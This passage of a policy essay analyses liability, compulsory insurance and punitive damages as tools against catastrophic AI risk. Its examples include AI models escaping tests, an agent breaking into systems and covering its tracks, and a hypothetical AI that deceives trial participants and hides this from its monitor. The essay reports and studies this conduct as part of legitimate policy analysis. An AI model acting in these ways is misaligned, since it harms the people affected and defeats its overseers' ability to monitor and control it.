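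### Designing a mandate

Massachusetts made insurance compulsory for drivers in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

A legislature would first have to decide who must insure. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, along with strict liability for some harms and wider punitive damages. It predicts that self-driving cars will reduce demand for ordinary car insurance, because liability will move from drivers to manufacturers, which can more easily bear the risk themselves. AI agents and cyberattacks create larger risks, which might lead policymakers to require developers to insure. Requiring only users to insure would miss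 some of the worst cases, since a terrorist group that used a model to build a weapon would have few assets for a court to seize. Several employees of a Japanese insurance group co-wrote the report, which describes cover for agents and cyber risks as a growth market.

The duty to insure would have to begin before a developer tests a model that might be able to do serious damage. A duty that began only at release would not have applied to the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

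The minimum cover could depend on what the model can do. A model would need little cover unless it could break into computer networks or help a novice make a pathogen, in which case it would need far more. Weil and colleagues suggest that developers might have to show they can pay damages in proportion to the potential harm of their systems. But if a dangerous test result raised the required cover, developers would have a reason to run weak tests. An outside body would probably have to run them instead, and it would face the difficulty Ramakrishnan raised about strict liability, which is that nobody can cleanly separate dangerous capabilities from ordinary ones.

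*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists the tools that insurers use to keep policyholders careful. With these tools, an insurer covering an AI developer might examine the developer's test results and security to set a premium, make the developer pay the first part of any loss, and require certain practices, such as monitoring how customers use the model. It might also check during the policy that the developer keeps to those practices.

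Insurers can also refuse to pay when a customer has broken the terms of the policy. That encourages care, but it would leave victims with nothing if the developer could not pay either. A mandate could require the insurer to compensate the victims first and then recover the money from the developer.

If every insurer refused to offer cover, the developer would have to stop. The law could let it show sufficient assets instead, but Shavell considers such a rule too blunt. A chemical plant might be able to cause several million dollars of harm even though its expected harm was only $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude an owner who could easily pay the $100,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solution to the Judgment-Proof*, warns that insurance requirements can also shut out firms with few assets. For risks too large for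 private insurers, Trout favours a government insurer that charges premiums according to risk, which would work like a tax on dangerous activity.

Some companies insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary they own and fund. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with a captive that insures only its owner, because the money at stake would still be the developer's own and no independent party would have assessed the risk.

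### The nuclear precedent

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, after private insurers made clear they would not cover commercial nuclear power at a price utilities could pay. As CSIS describes the current arrangement, each operator covers a first layer of the risk privately. If an accident costs more than that, all operators contribute to a second layer, and the federal government backs both. The Act, which Congress has extended to 2065, also caps liability.

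*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and would have to insure against this liability. Their liability would be limited, as in nuclear power, and exclusive, so victims could not sue anyone else. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers, advise them on preventing losses and lobby for stricter regulation.

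Weil objected to the cap, and the example above supports his objection. If the law capped the developer's liability at $30 billion and required insurance for all of it, the precaution would save the developer only $15 million, so the developer would still skip it. Reducing a $100 billion disaster to a $50 billion one would save the developer nothing, because it would owe $30 billion either way.

The shared layer may weaken incentives even more. CSIS cites a July 2026 report by 37 authors, including staff of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that sketches an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. If five developers shared a $20 billion pool equally and owed nothing beyond it, a developer that caused a $100 billion disaster would bear $4.5 billion, which is its own $500 million plus a fifth of the pool. The precaution would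 save it about $2 million a year, compared with $10 million without the scheme.

The other four developers would save $8 million between them, which would give them some reason to press the first one to be careful. But even all five together would save only about $10 million from a precaution that costs $30 million. Such a pool would help victims, who could claim up to $20.5 billion in total. To improve deterrence, it would have to be much larger and charge riskier developers more.

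CSIS doubts the nuclear comparison for a different reason. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, in known places and under one regulator, and an accident at one causes a single local loss. A defect in an AI model used by thousands of businesses could cause losses at all of them at once. This is a good reason not to copy the Act for every business that uses AI, but it is less persuasive against a mandate for frontier developers, which are fewer than reactors and easy to identify.

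### Whether anyone would sell the cover

An insurer can afford to pay for a house fire because few of the houses it insures burn down at the same time. AI losses may not be independent in this way. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, judged generative AI against nine standard tests of insurability. CSIS reports that generative AI failed three of the tests and raised serious difficulties on five. The failed tests included those on the size of the largest possible loss and on the insurer's ability to see how customers use AI.

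Insurers also have little data for setting prices. CSIS notes that known losses range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a false answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. There is no record of an AI disaster that cost $100 billion.

Trout finds that even in established lines of business, no company's policies together cover more than about $20 billion. These policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the main ways an AI catastrophe could happen.

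AI companies actually have far less cover. CSIS cites an October 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Specialist insurers offer up to $25 million or $50 million per customer. In the filing for its share sale in October 2026, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). It also stated that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Insurance did not fully pay for the copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

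Ordinary businesses are losing cover as well. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups filed to exclude AI from their policies in 2026, and that by April state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from large insurers. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover over an accusation alone. AIG obtained permission for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. After several AI models escaped from tests, the exclusions seemed likely to widen, since the company that drafts standard policy wording was already working on an exclusion for AI agents. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

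Some insurers do offer AI cover. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026, and Munich Re sells policies that pay out if an AI system performs worse than agreed. Abraham and Sharkey think that fears about insurability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will grow, as it did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about everyday claims, but cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and a market that covers chatbot errors would not necessarily supply $80 billion of cover for one developer.

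A requirement to carry insurance acts as a ban when the insurance is unavailable. CSIS gives an example from shipping, where nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry a certain type of liability insurance. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for Iranian oil, and most of the world's tankers stopped carrying the oil. A rule that required $10 billion of commercial AI cover would have a similar effect on a developer that could buy only $300 million. One suggestion from 2023 was for $10 billion to $100 billion of cover, but Trout thinks no company can buy more than $20 billion.

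Some people would welcome this result because they think nobody should run a risk that no insurer will accept. But an insurer may refuse to cover an acceptable risk because it has no data on it. A legislature that did not want a ban could start with a low minimum level of cover and raise it as the insurance market grew, or count a developer's own assets towards the requirement.

The largest developers now have considerable assets. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. A developer with that much money could pay for a $100 billion disaster, so it would take the $30 million precaution even without insurance. Trout finds little evidence that the major developers are judgment-proof, and expects insurance to correct the problem mainly at smaller ones. This view seems too optimistic about the worst disasters. Anthropic has also committed to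 spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so its suppliers might compete with victims for its remaining assets. And $131 billion would not cover harm of several hundred billion dollars. For harm on that scale, another $20 billion of insurance would make only a modest difference.

### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Insurers have reduced risk in some industries. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling companies as evidence that firms with limited assets take less care and that compulsory insurance can help. Fire insurers founded the association that still writes model fire codes for the United States, and car insurers funded a research institute whose crash tests have influenced how manufacturers design cars.

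Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging example. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study CSIS summarises, conclude that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and paid little attention to their customers' security. The insurers set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. By reimbursing ransoms, they may even have helped to finance the criminals. CSIS attributes this weak oversight to the insurers' inability to see inside their customers' systems. It recommends that governments license private bodies to verify AI systems, an idea developed by Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored CSIS's research.

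Trout, who works for an AI insurer, argues that insurance can help most with rare disasters that harm people other than a company's customers. Customers stop buying a product that is unsafe for them, but they have less reason to react when it endangers others. Company founders also tend to be overconfident about events that have never happened. Trout does not expect the market to solve this problem on its own, partly because competing insurers may underprice risk to win business. He would prefer a single insurer that covers only catastrophic risks, ideally owned by the AI developers.

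An insurer owned jointly by AI developers could afford to study AI safety in depth, and the developers would share the cost of each other's accidents. But they would also be setting their own rules, and they might all prefer lenient ones when racing to release new models. A regulator would probably have to supervise the insurer.

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, already makes its cover conditional on a safety standard for AI agents, with outside tests every quarter. Shavell's result requires this sort of inspection, but the company's policies cover at most $50 million.

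In 2023, a government could fairly easily have required a modest amount of cover, because standard business policies had not yet begun to exclude AI, though hardly any insurer sold policies specifically for it. Requiring enough cover to influence decisions about catastrophes would have been much harder, because it would have needed inspectors, a rule for setting the minimum and probably a new insurer or industry pool. Setting these up would have taken more than the short clause that could have created strict liability.

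## Punitive damages for near-miss harms

Some AI catastrophes would cause losses far beyond what insurance and a developer's own assets could cover. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes an example from Ball in which a malicious user of an Anthropic model causes $5 trillion of damage in a cyberattack. Ball put Anthropic's value at $800 billion, so even if the victims took the whole company, at least $4.2 trillion of their losses would go unpaid. Trout thinks insurers could supply about $20 billion of cover, which would hardly reduce that shortfall, and after a still larger disaster there might be nobody left to sue.

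Two proposals, one by the economist Robin Hanson and one by Weil, would charge developers for such risks before a catastrophe happens, when a smaller harm of the same kind reaches court. The developer would pay compensatory damages for the injury that took place and punitive damages for the far worse outcome it had risked.

Weil illustrates the idea with an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. Too few people volunteer, so the system deceives or coerces others into taking part. It hides this from the staff and from a weaker AI system meant to monitor it. Some participants suffer severe side effects and sue. Weil considers this a near miss because the developer could not have been confident that a system willing to do this would fail in such a limited way. A similar system with larger ambitions might have behaved well until it could do much more damage.

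Both proposals require an actual injury. If the developer had found the same tendency to deceive in a closed test, the result might have been just as alarming, but nobody would have had a claim. The same is true if police arrest a terrorist who has designed a pathogen using a model but has not yet released it.

### Hanson's formula

Hanson published his proposal in a 2023 blog post, *Foom Liability*. "Foom" refers to a scenario in which an AI system working to improve itself makes a huge, secret breakthrough, quickly becomes vastly more capable, and ends up with very different goals. Its owners don't notice or don't act until it can resist them, and it then kills everyone.

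Hanson is less worried about this than some people. He wanted a policy that would do a lot of good if the risk was high and little harm if it was low. He reasoned that this scenario requires many specific things to go wrong, so incidents in which only some of them go wrong should be much more common. For example, a system might try to hide its plans and fail. Developers who had to pay heavily for those incidents would also work to prevent the worst case.

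He proposed strict liability for certain harms caused by AI, compulsory insurance, and damages set by a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the amount the developer owes, and H is the harm the victims suffered. M is a fixed sum greater than zero and F is a multiplier greater than one, both of which lawmakers would choose. N is the number of the following conditions that helped to cause the harm:

- the system was improving itself
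- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner was negligent in monitoring it
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property that did not belong to its owners

Suppose M is $10 million, F is 2, and the victims suffered $5 million of harm. If one condition contributed, the developer owes $15 million × 2, or $30 million. If five did, it owes $15 million × 32, or $480 million. If all eight did, it owes $3.84 billion.

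The fixed sum M matters most when a dangerous incident happens to do little damage. If five conditions contributed to an incident that cost the victims only $10,000, the developer would owe about $320 million. Without M, it would owe $320,000, which a large company would barely notice.

The conditions are harder to apply than the arithmetic, and each disputed condition doubles the damages if the court finds that it was met. The AI agent that disabled a hospital's computers, for example, did $4 million of damage. It acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks and covered its tracks, so N is at least 3 and the developer owes $112 million. If the court decides that using a leaked password was theft, the developer owes $224 million. If the court also finds that the developer monitored the agent negligently, the damages rise to $448 million.

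Weil raised this difficulty on Filan's podcast AXRP, saying that many of the conditions are matters of degree, that he saw little reason to weight them equally, and that the formula seemed fairly arbitrary. Hanson had wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil thinks they would still have plenty. With F set at 2, the formula is accurate only if each extra condition makes a catastrophe about twice as likely, and nobody has measured that. Hanson left the values of M and F open for debate.

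The formula does have the advantage of being fairly predictable. Weil accepts that a legislature could write a simple formula into a statute and require juries to follow it, if the formula were good enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, replied to Hanson's proposal that he "could see it actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide.

### Weil's method

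Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, bases punitive damages on the size of the risk. He wants developers to expect to pay for as much harm as they should expect to cause. Ordinary damages can do this for harms that a developer or its insurer could pay for. Punitive damages would address uninsurable risks, meaning risks of harms that are too large for anyone to pay for or that no court would survive.

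Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, roughly the cost of a million deaths at the $10 million per life that US regulators use. The expected harm is $100 million. Suppose the model also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller, related harm that the developer can pay for. Only one such release in a hundred leads to a lawsuit, so the award has to be $10 billion, a hundred times the expected harm, for the developer to pay $100 million per release on average.

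The award depends heavily on the estimated chance of catastrophe, as the table shows.

| Chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe | Expected harm | Punitive award, if the related harm has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $100 billion |

The largest award would be more than some developers could pay, which is the problem punitive damages were supposed to solve. The developer in the insurance example had $20 billion of assets, so even with $20 billion of cover it could pay only $40 billion. Its average payment would be $400 million for a release that causes $1 billion of expected harm. Anthropic's reported $131 billion would be enough for one such award but not two.

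The right award depends just as much on how often near misses occur. In Weil's example, 100 participants in the drug trial each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. That is $2 billion of expected harm, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages. But the $2 billion total makes the developer pay for the expected harm on average only if the deployment was certain to lead to such a lawsuit. If the chance of one was 1%, the total would have to be $200 billion.

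Weil also has a formula for dividing punitive damages among the people who sue. With U standing for the expected uninsurable harm, a plaintiff's share S is:

S = U × (Cp ÷ Ct) × (Ep ÷ Ea)

Cp is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and Ct is the total compensatory damages the system could be expected to cause. If a system has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of payable harm, Ct is $100,000. When that harm occurs, the plaintiffs' combined damages are a hundred times Ct, which explains the hundredfold increase in the earlier example.

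Ep measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the chance of this injury also halve the catastrophic risk, Ep is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, Ep is 0.2. Ea is the average of this figure across all the payable harms.

Suppose a court divides $100 million between two groups with equal compensatory damages. The system deceived the first group (Ep = 1) and gave the second group honest but mistaken advice (Ep = 0.2). The first group receives about $83 million and the second about $17 million. A developer therefore gains most from preventing the kind of failure that might lead to a catastrophe.

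The method also needs a dividing line between insurable and uninsurable harm. On AXRP, Weil said that current insurance policies seem to cover up to about $10 billion, though he assumed $1 trillion in his paper. He would set the line low at first and raise it for any developer that proved it could buy more coverage.

### Who estimates the risk

Under Weil's method, a jury would hear experts from both sides and estimate how large a risk the developer should have seen in the particular system when it chose to train or release it. The jury would not have to decide how likely AI in general is to cause human extinction. The way the system failed would be useful evidence, but Weil warns against reading too much into it, because the developer could not have known that the system would fail in that way.

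Researchers could help by testing whether a model can cause each type of disaster and how likely it would be to do so. The total expected harm from these scenarios would be a minimum estimate, since the tests would inevitably miss some scenarios.

State law may also undervalue deaths. On AXRP, Weil explained that in almost every state, a wrongful-death claim covers what the survivors lost but not the value of the life to the person who died. Applied literally, this rule would make damages for a quick and painless human extinction zero, because there would be no survivors. Weil doubts that any court would go that far, but he wants legislatures to change the rule.

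Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that courts' estimates would be ad hoc, vary widely and leave out much of the available information. Developers might then decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than good safety research.

Weil answers that juries do not have to be accurate, because developers respond to the average award they expect. If juries err equally in both directions, he argues, the incentive is about right. But this assumes that developers can pay the highest awards. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, nine juries in ten award no punitive damages, and the tenth awards $100 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer that can pay only $40 billion will pay $4 billion on average.

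Weil also argues that regulation, like any other policy for reducing AI risk, depends on an estimate of that risk. This is true, but regulators can often manage with a rougher estimate than a jury needs. A rule that requires a $30 million precaution to halve a risk is worthwhile if the expected harm is above $60 million. A jury has to set a specific award, and experts on AI catastrophe could easily disagree by a factor of ten, which could make the award $10 billion or $100 billion.

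Trout would have the government charge for uninsurable risks in advance. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on a regular survey of independent experts and developers. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a technique that pays respondents more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. In theory, each respondent does best by answering honestly if they expect most of the others to do the same. Developers would want to understate the risk, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

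Weil prefers liability to a tax because he thinks nobody can judge a system's risk well enough at release. Trout's fee would at least apply to risks that never produce a smaller injury, but Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing.

### Suppressed incidents

A developer could respond to punitive damages by preventing small incidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. For example, it might train a system never to deceive participants in a drug trial, but not fix whatever would make the system dangerous in a more powerful position. Weil acknowledges this as a potential Goodhart problem, in which a measure tends to become less reliable once people try to improve their score on it. He replies that courts should give heavy weight to the link between the injury and the catastrophic risk, which Ep measures.

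His method also prevents a developer from lowering its expected punitive damages by making near misses less likely without reducing the catastrophic risk. Suppose the developer with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss halves the chance of a near miss, from 1% to 0.5%, but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged. The correct award rises from $10 billion to $20 billion, so the developer still expects to pay $100 million in punitive damages. If it halves the catastrophic risk instead, its expected payment falls to $50 million.

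This safeguard fails when near misses become very rare. If the developer reduces the chance of one to 0.1%, the correct award is $100 billion. A developer that can pay at most $40 billion then expects to pay only $40 million, which saves it $60 million without making a catastrophe less likely. If it eliminates near misses, it pays no punitive damages at all. The jury would also have to know how rare the developer had made near misses, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

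### Catastrophes without warning

Near misses might be rare even if nobody suppresses them, which would limit the harms that punitive damages can address. In his *Noema* essay, Weil puts the limit at the largest insurable amount multiplied by the number of near misses per catastrophe. If the largest insurable amount is $10 billion, punitive damages can address harms of up to $10 trillion when there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but only $100 billion when there are ten.

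Human extinction is far beyond either figure. At $10 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so there would have to be eight million near misses for every extinction. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to $80 billion of expected harm. A developer that could pay only $40 billion would not bear the full cost of that risk even if a near miss were certain. Punitive damages could still make the developer far more careful, but not as careful as Weil wants.

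On AXRP, Filan suggested that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, with few failures in between. Weil gave several reasons to expect some such failures. A system might try to seize control and fail, or it might have narrow goals and not care whether anyone caught it afterwards. Even if one system was unlikely to produce a near miss, a slightly different version might, and the developer could not be sure in advance which version it had built. Weil added that near misses do not have to be frequent, or even happen, as long as developers believe they are likely enough to be worth preventing.

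In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) writes that the punitive damages he proposes would not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots, his other term for near misses. In *Noema*, he suggests that governments might need to approve AI systems before release in such cases, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

The strength of this objection probably depends on the type of catastrophe. AI agents that act outside their developers' control seem to cause smaller incidents first, as when the OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Misuse of a model to make a pathogen is a harder case, because a failed attempt may injure nobody and the first successful one could be the catastrophe.

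### Malice and recklessness

US courts usually award punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Recklessness is close to gross negligence, which Weil described on AXRP as conduct that "even a normal unreasonable person" would avoid. Few AI developers are likely to behave that badly. Requiring malice or recklessness also fits poorly with strict liability, which applies even to careful developers.

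Weil replies that the main purpose of punitive damages does not depend on malice. He draws on the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who argue that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability. If only one victim in four sues, each successful plaintiff should win four times the harm, whatever the defendant's state of mind. A developer whose system causes an uninsurable catastrophe also escapes most of its liability.

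Courts have not adopted this argument in more than twenty years, and Weil does not expect them to for AI. They would probably have to change the rule for every kind of tort, whereas a state legislature could remove the requirement for AI alone. Weil still thinks lawyers should make the argument in court, partly because losing would show legislators that the law needed changing.

### Constitutional limits

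A statute would also have to satisfy the due process clause of the U.S. Constitution, which limits punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court (1996) applied this limit in *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore*. BMW had sold Dr Gore a car as new without telling him it had been refinished. His loss was $4,000, and the Alabama courts awarded him $2 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court ruled the award grossly excessive, because a defendant must have fair notice of how severe a penalty might be. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the actual or potential harm to the plaintiff, and what civil penalties the law provides for similar conduct.

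In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. It added that when compensatory damages are already substantial, the limit may be an equal amount. The insurer had refused to settle claims against a customer who caused a fatal car crash, and had assured him that his assets were safe. A jury awarded the customer and his wife $145 million in punitive damages, on top of compensatory damages that the trial judge reduced to $1 million.

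The punitive damages in Weil's drug-trial example are 200 times the compensatory damages. If punitive damages were limited to nine times compensatory damages, the participants could receive $90 million in punitive damages instead of $2 billion. If they were limited to the same amount as compensatory damages, the participants could receive only $10 million. Even under the higher limit, the developer would pay less than 5% of the expected harm.

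The Court has left some room for higher awards. In *Gore*, it said that a higher ratio may be justified when an injury is hard to detect. It also cited its 1993 decision in *TXO*, which compared the punitive award with both the plaintiffs' actual loss and the harm "likely to result". The Court upheld a $10 million award in that case because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victims millions of dollars if it had succeeded. A near miss also involves harm that could have been much worse. But the drug-trial system had only a 1 in 500 chance of causing a catastrophe, which is too low to call the harm "likely", and the people at risk in *TXO* were the plaintiffs themselves.

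Nearly all the victims of a catastrophe would be people who were not part of the lawsuit. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming such people. In *State Farm*, it also rejected an argument much like Polinsky and Shavell's. Utah's highest court had justified the $145 million award partly by arguing that the insurer would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. The Supreme Court answered that this had little to do with the harm to the couple who sued.

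Weil replies that developers would know in advance from a statute what they might have to pay, which might satisfy much of the Court's concern about notice. That seems right, and a statute might also help with the comparison to civil penalties, because the legislature would have set the penalty itself. But notice would not obviously overcome the limits on ratios or on punishment for harm to other people. A state statute would also face the problem that the Court in *Gore* allowed Alabama to consider only the interests of its own consumers, while most of the risk from a frontier model falls on people in other states and countries.

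A government that wanted Weil's method in 2023 would therefore have needed legislation, preferably federal, and courts might still have cut the awards drastically. Trout's fee would probably be safer from such cuts, because it is a charge for a dangerous activity and does not depend on a jury deciding to punish anyone.

### Who should receive the money

Each participant in Weil's drug trial would receive $20.1 million for an injury that caused $100,000 in harm. Awards that large might lead some people to welcome or exaggerate an injury. The developer's incentive depends only on how much it pays, so victims do not need to receive all of the money. Weil suggests putting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. Hanson added a note to *Foom Liability* in June 2024 proposing that much of the money go to "a much more diffuse recipient" than the victims.

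A safety fund would help with a problem that liability does not solve. Weil points out that developers can copy one another's safety research, so each has a reason to spend too little on it, even if it expects to pay for the harm it causes. Trout would spend the revenue from his fee similarly, with developers choosing which research projects to support and the government adding the most money to projects that attracted many contributors.

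Victims would still need a large enough share of the punitive damages to make a lawsuit worthwhile, since they would have to prove their own injuries and also pay for experts on catastrophic risk. Some may prefer a private deal, as Hugging Face's chief executive did when he asked OpenAI for computing power. If nobody sues after a near miss, the developer pays nothing for having risked a catastrophe.

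## What the measures of 2023 said about liability

The AI policy texts that governments adopted in 2023 contained almost nothing about liability. Several of the bills and frameworks that legislators proposed did include it, though mostly for everyday harms such as deepfakes, and none of them became law. Hanson's proposal shows that people outside government were discussing liability too.

### The texts that governments adopted

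The table covers the five main measures of 2023 and the policy paper that the British government published in March. The last column shows what each text contained about liability, damages, insurance or compensation for people harmed by AI.

| Text | Whom it bound | What it asked for | Liability, damages, insurance or compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK white paper (March) | Nobody directly | Existing regulators to apply five general principles | Postponed any decision on liability |
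| White House voluntary commitments (July) | Seven companies, by their own promise | Safety tests, security for model weights, information-sharing, labels for AI-generated content | Nothing |
| Executive Order 14110 (October) | Federal agencies and developers of the largest models | Reports to the government on training, security and test results | Nothing for people harmed by AI |
| Hiroshima code of conduct (October) | Nobody | Risk assessment, monitoring of incidents, public reporting, security | Nothing |
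| Bletchley Declaration (November) | Nobody | Cooperation between governments on identifying and managing risks | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, as agreed in December | Companies that make, sell or use AI in the EU, once in force | Testing, documentation and incident reports, with fines for breaches | References to existing liability law, and insurance for inspection bodies only |

The British government at least recognised, in its white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, that existing law might place responsibility on the wrong company in an AI supply chain. But it concluded that it was too soon to make decisions about liability, and promised to consult experts. One of the white paper's five principles was that people should be able to contest harmful AI decisions and seek redress. This principle would help someone refused a loan more than it would help a hospital whose computers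 an AI agent had disabled.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists eight commitments the companies made in July on safety, security and trust. The first was red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore release a model as capable as GPT-4 without having promised to test it.

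A second group of companies made similar promises in September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) compared each of this group's new models with the company's own best model, so the promises also covered companies behind the frontier. Both groups intended to keep their promises until regulation on the same issues came into force. Neither set of promises addressed what a company would owe to anyone its model harmed.

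*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) was more specific about catastrophic risks. It covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Its examples were models that make it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons, that enable powerful cyberattacks, or that evade human control through deception. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, its reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

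The US executive order required developers of frontier models to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model weights, the results of their safety tests, and what they had done to meet safety objectives. But it did not require them to hold back a model that failed its tests. The United States therefore had a reporting requirement for frontier models, but no new liability rules or binding safety standards.

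President Biden's executive order on AI fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and never mentions liability or damages. It mentions insurance only in the context of unemployment and compensation only in the sense of workers' pay. Biden did include a reminder that new technology "does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations", and he told officials to consider remedies for people harmed by the government's own AI decisions. The last section states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a hospital could not have sued a developer under it for failing to report a dangerous test result. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as Government Technology's *Trump Executive Order Aims to Position U.S. as AI Leader* reports.

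The order might still have helped some plaintiffs in negligence suits. It gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for testing models, and a jury could have used them to decide what a careful developer does. If plaintiffs could get the test results that developers had to report, they could have used them to show what a developer knew about a danger. But neither the order nor the other measures of 2023 settled whether following the guidelines would protect a developer in court, or whether ignoring them would count as carelessness.

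The two international texts had no legal force. The Hiroshima code listed eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, such as assessing risks before release and watching for misuse afterwards. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and wrote that frontier developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, by which they meant testing and similar precautions. They did not discuss who would pay if the precautions failed.

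China's Interim Measures made providers of generative AI services legally responsible as producers of the content. This was a kind of liability, but it extended China's existing rules on online content and did not cover accidents like the one at the hospital.

### The EU AI Act

Of the five main measures, only the AI Act would impose binding safety duties on frontier developers. Under the December agreement, developers of the most capable general-purpose models would have to evaluate and secure them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A model would be presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

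The Act mentioned liability in a few places, mostly to confirm that existing law still applied. For example, a company that tested a system under a regulator's supervision would remain liable for any harm the test caused to others. The Act also required insurance, but only for the independent bodies that check certain high-risk systems before sale, not for the developers of those systems.

The Act relied on fines instead. For most breaches, the maximum was €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, even if its breach had contributed to €100 billion of harm. The fines would go to public authorities, so victims would still have to sue for compensation under other laws.

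European lawmakers were dealing with liability in separate legislation. On 14 December, less than a week after the deal on the AI Act, negotiators agreed on a revised Product Liability Directive that treated software as a product. The directive was a general law on defective products, so it does not count as a measure on advanced AI, but it partly explains why the AI Act barely addressed liability.

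### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

The US liability bill that got furthest in 2023 was about Section 230, which protects websites from suits over their users' posts. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act on 14 June. The announcement from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), gave deepfakes of real people as its example of the harm the senators had in mind.

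The U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023), a very short bill, would have stopped online services from using Section 230 as a defence when the conduct at issue involved generative AI. It kept the part of Section 230 that protects services when they remove objectionable material in good faith. It did not create a new right to sue, change what a plaintiff had to prove or require insurance.

The bill would have made little difference to the hospital, whose claim concerns a break-in by an AI agent rather than something a user posted. It mattered more for claims about what a chatbot writes, because it was unclear whether courts would treat a chatbot's answers as the company's own content. If they did, victims could sue without the bill.

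The bill might have affected other companies more. Suppose a social network used generative AI to summarise a user's false accusation against a neighbour. The neighbour could argue that the case "involves" generative AI and that the network should lose its protection for the original post as well. On 11 December, the think tank R Street Institute (2023) joined a coalition letter to the Senate's leaders that called the bill sweeping and warned that it would threaten free expression, content moderation and innovation.

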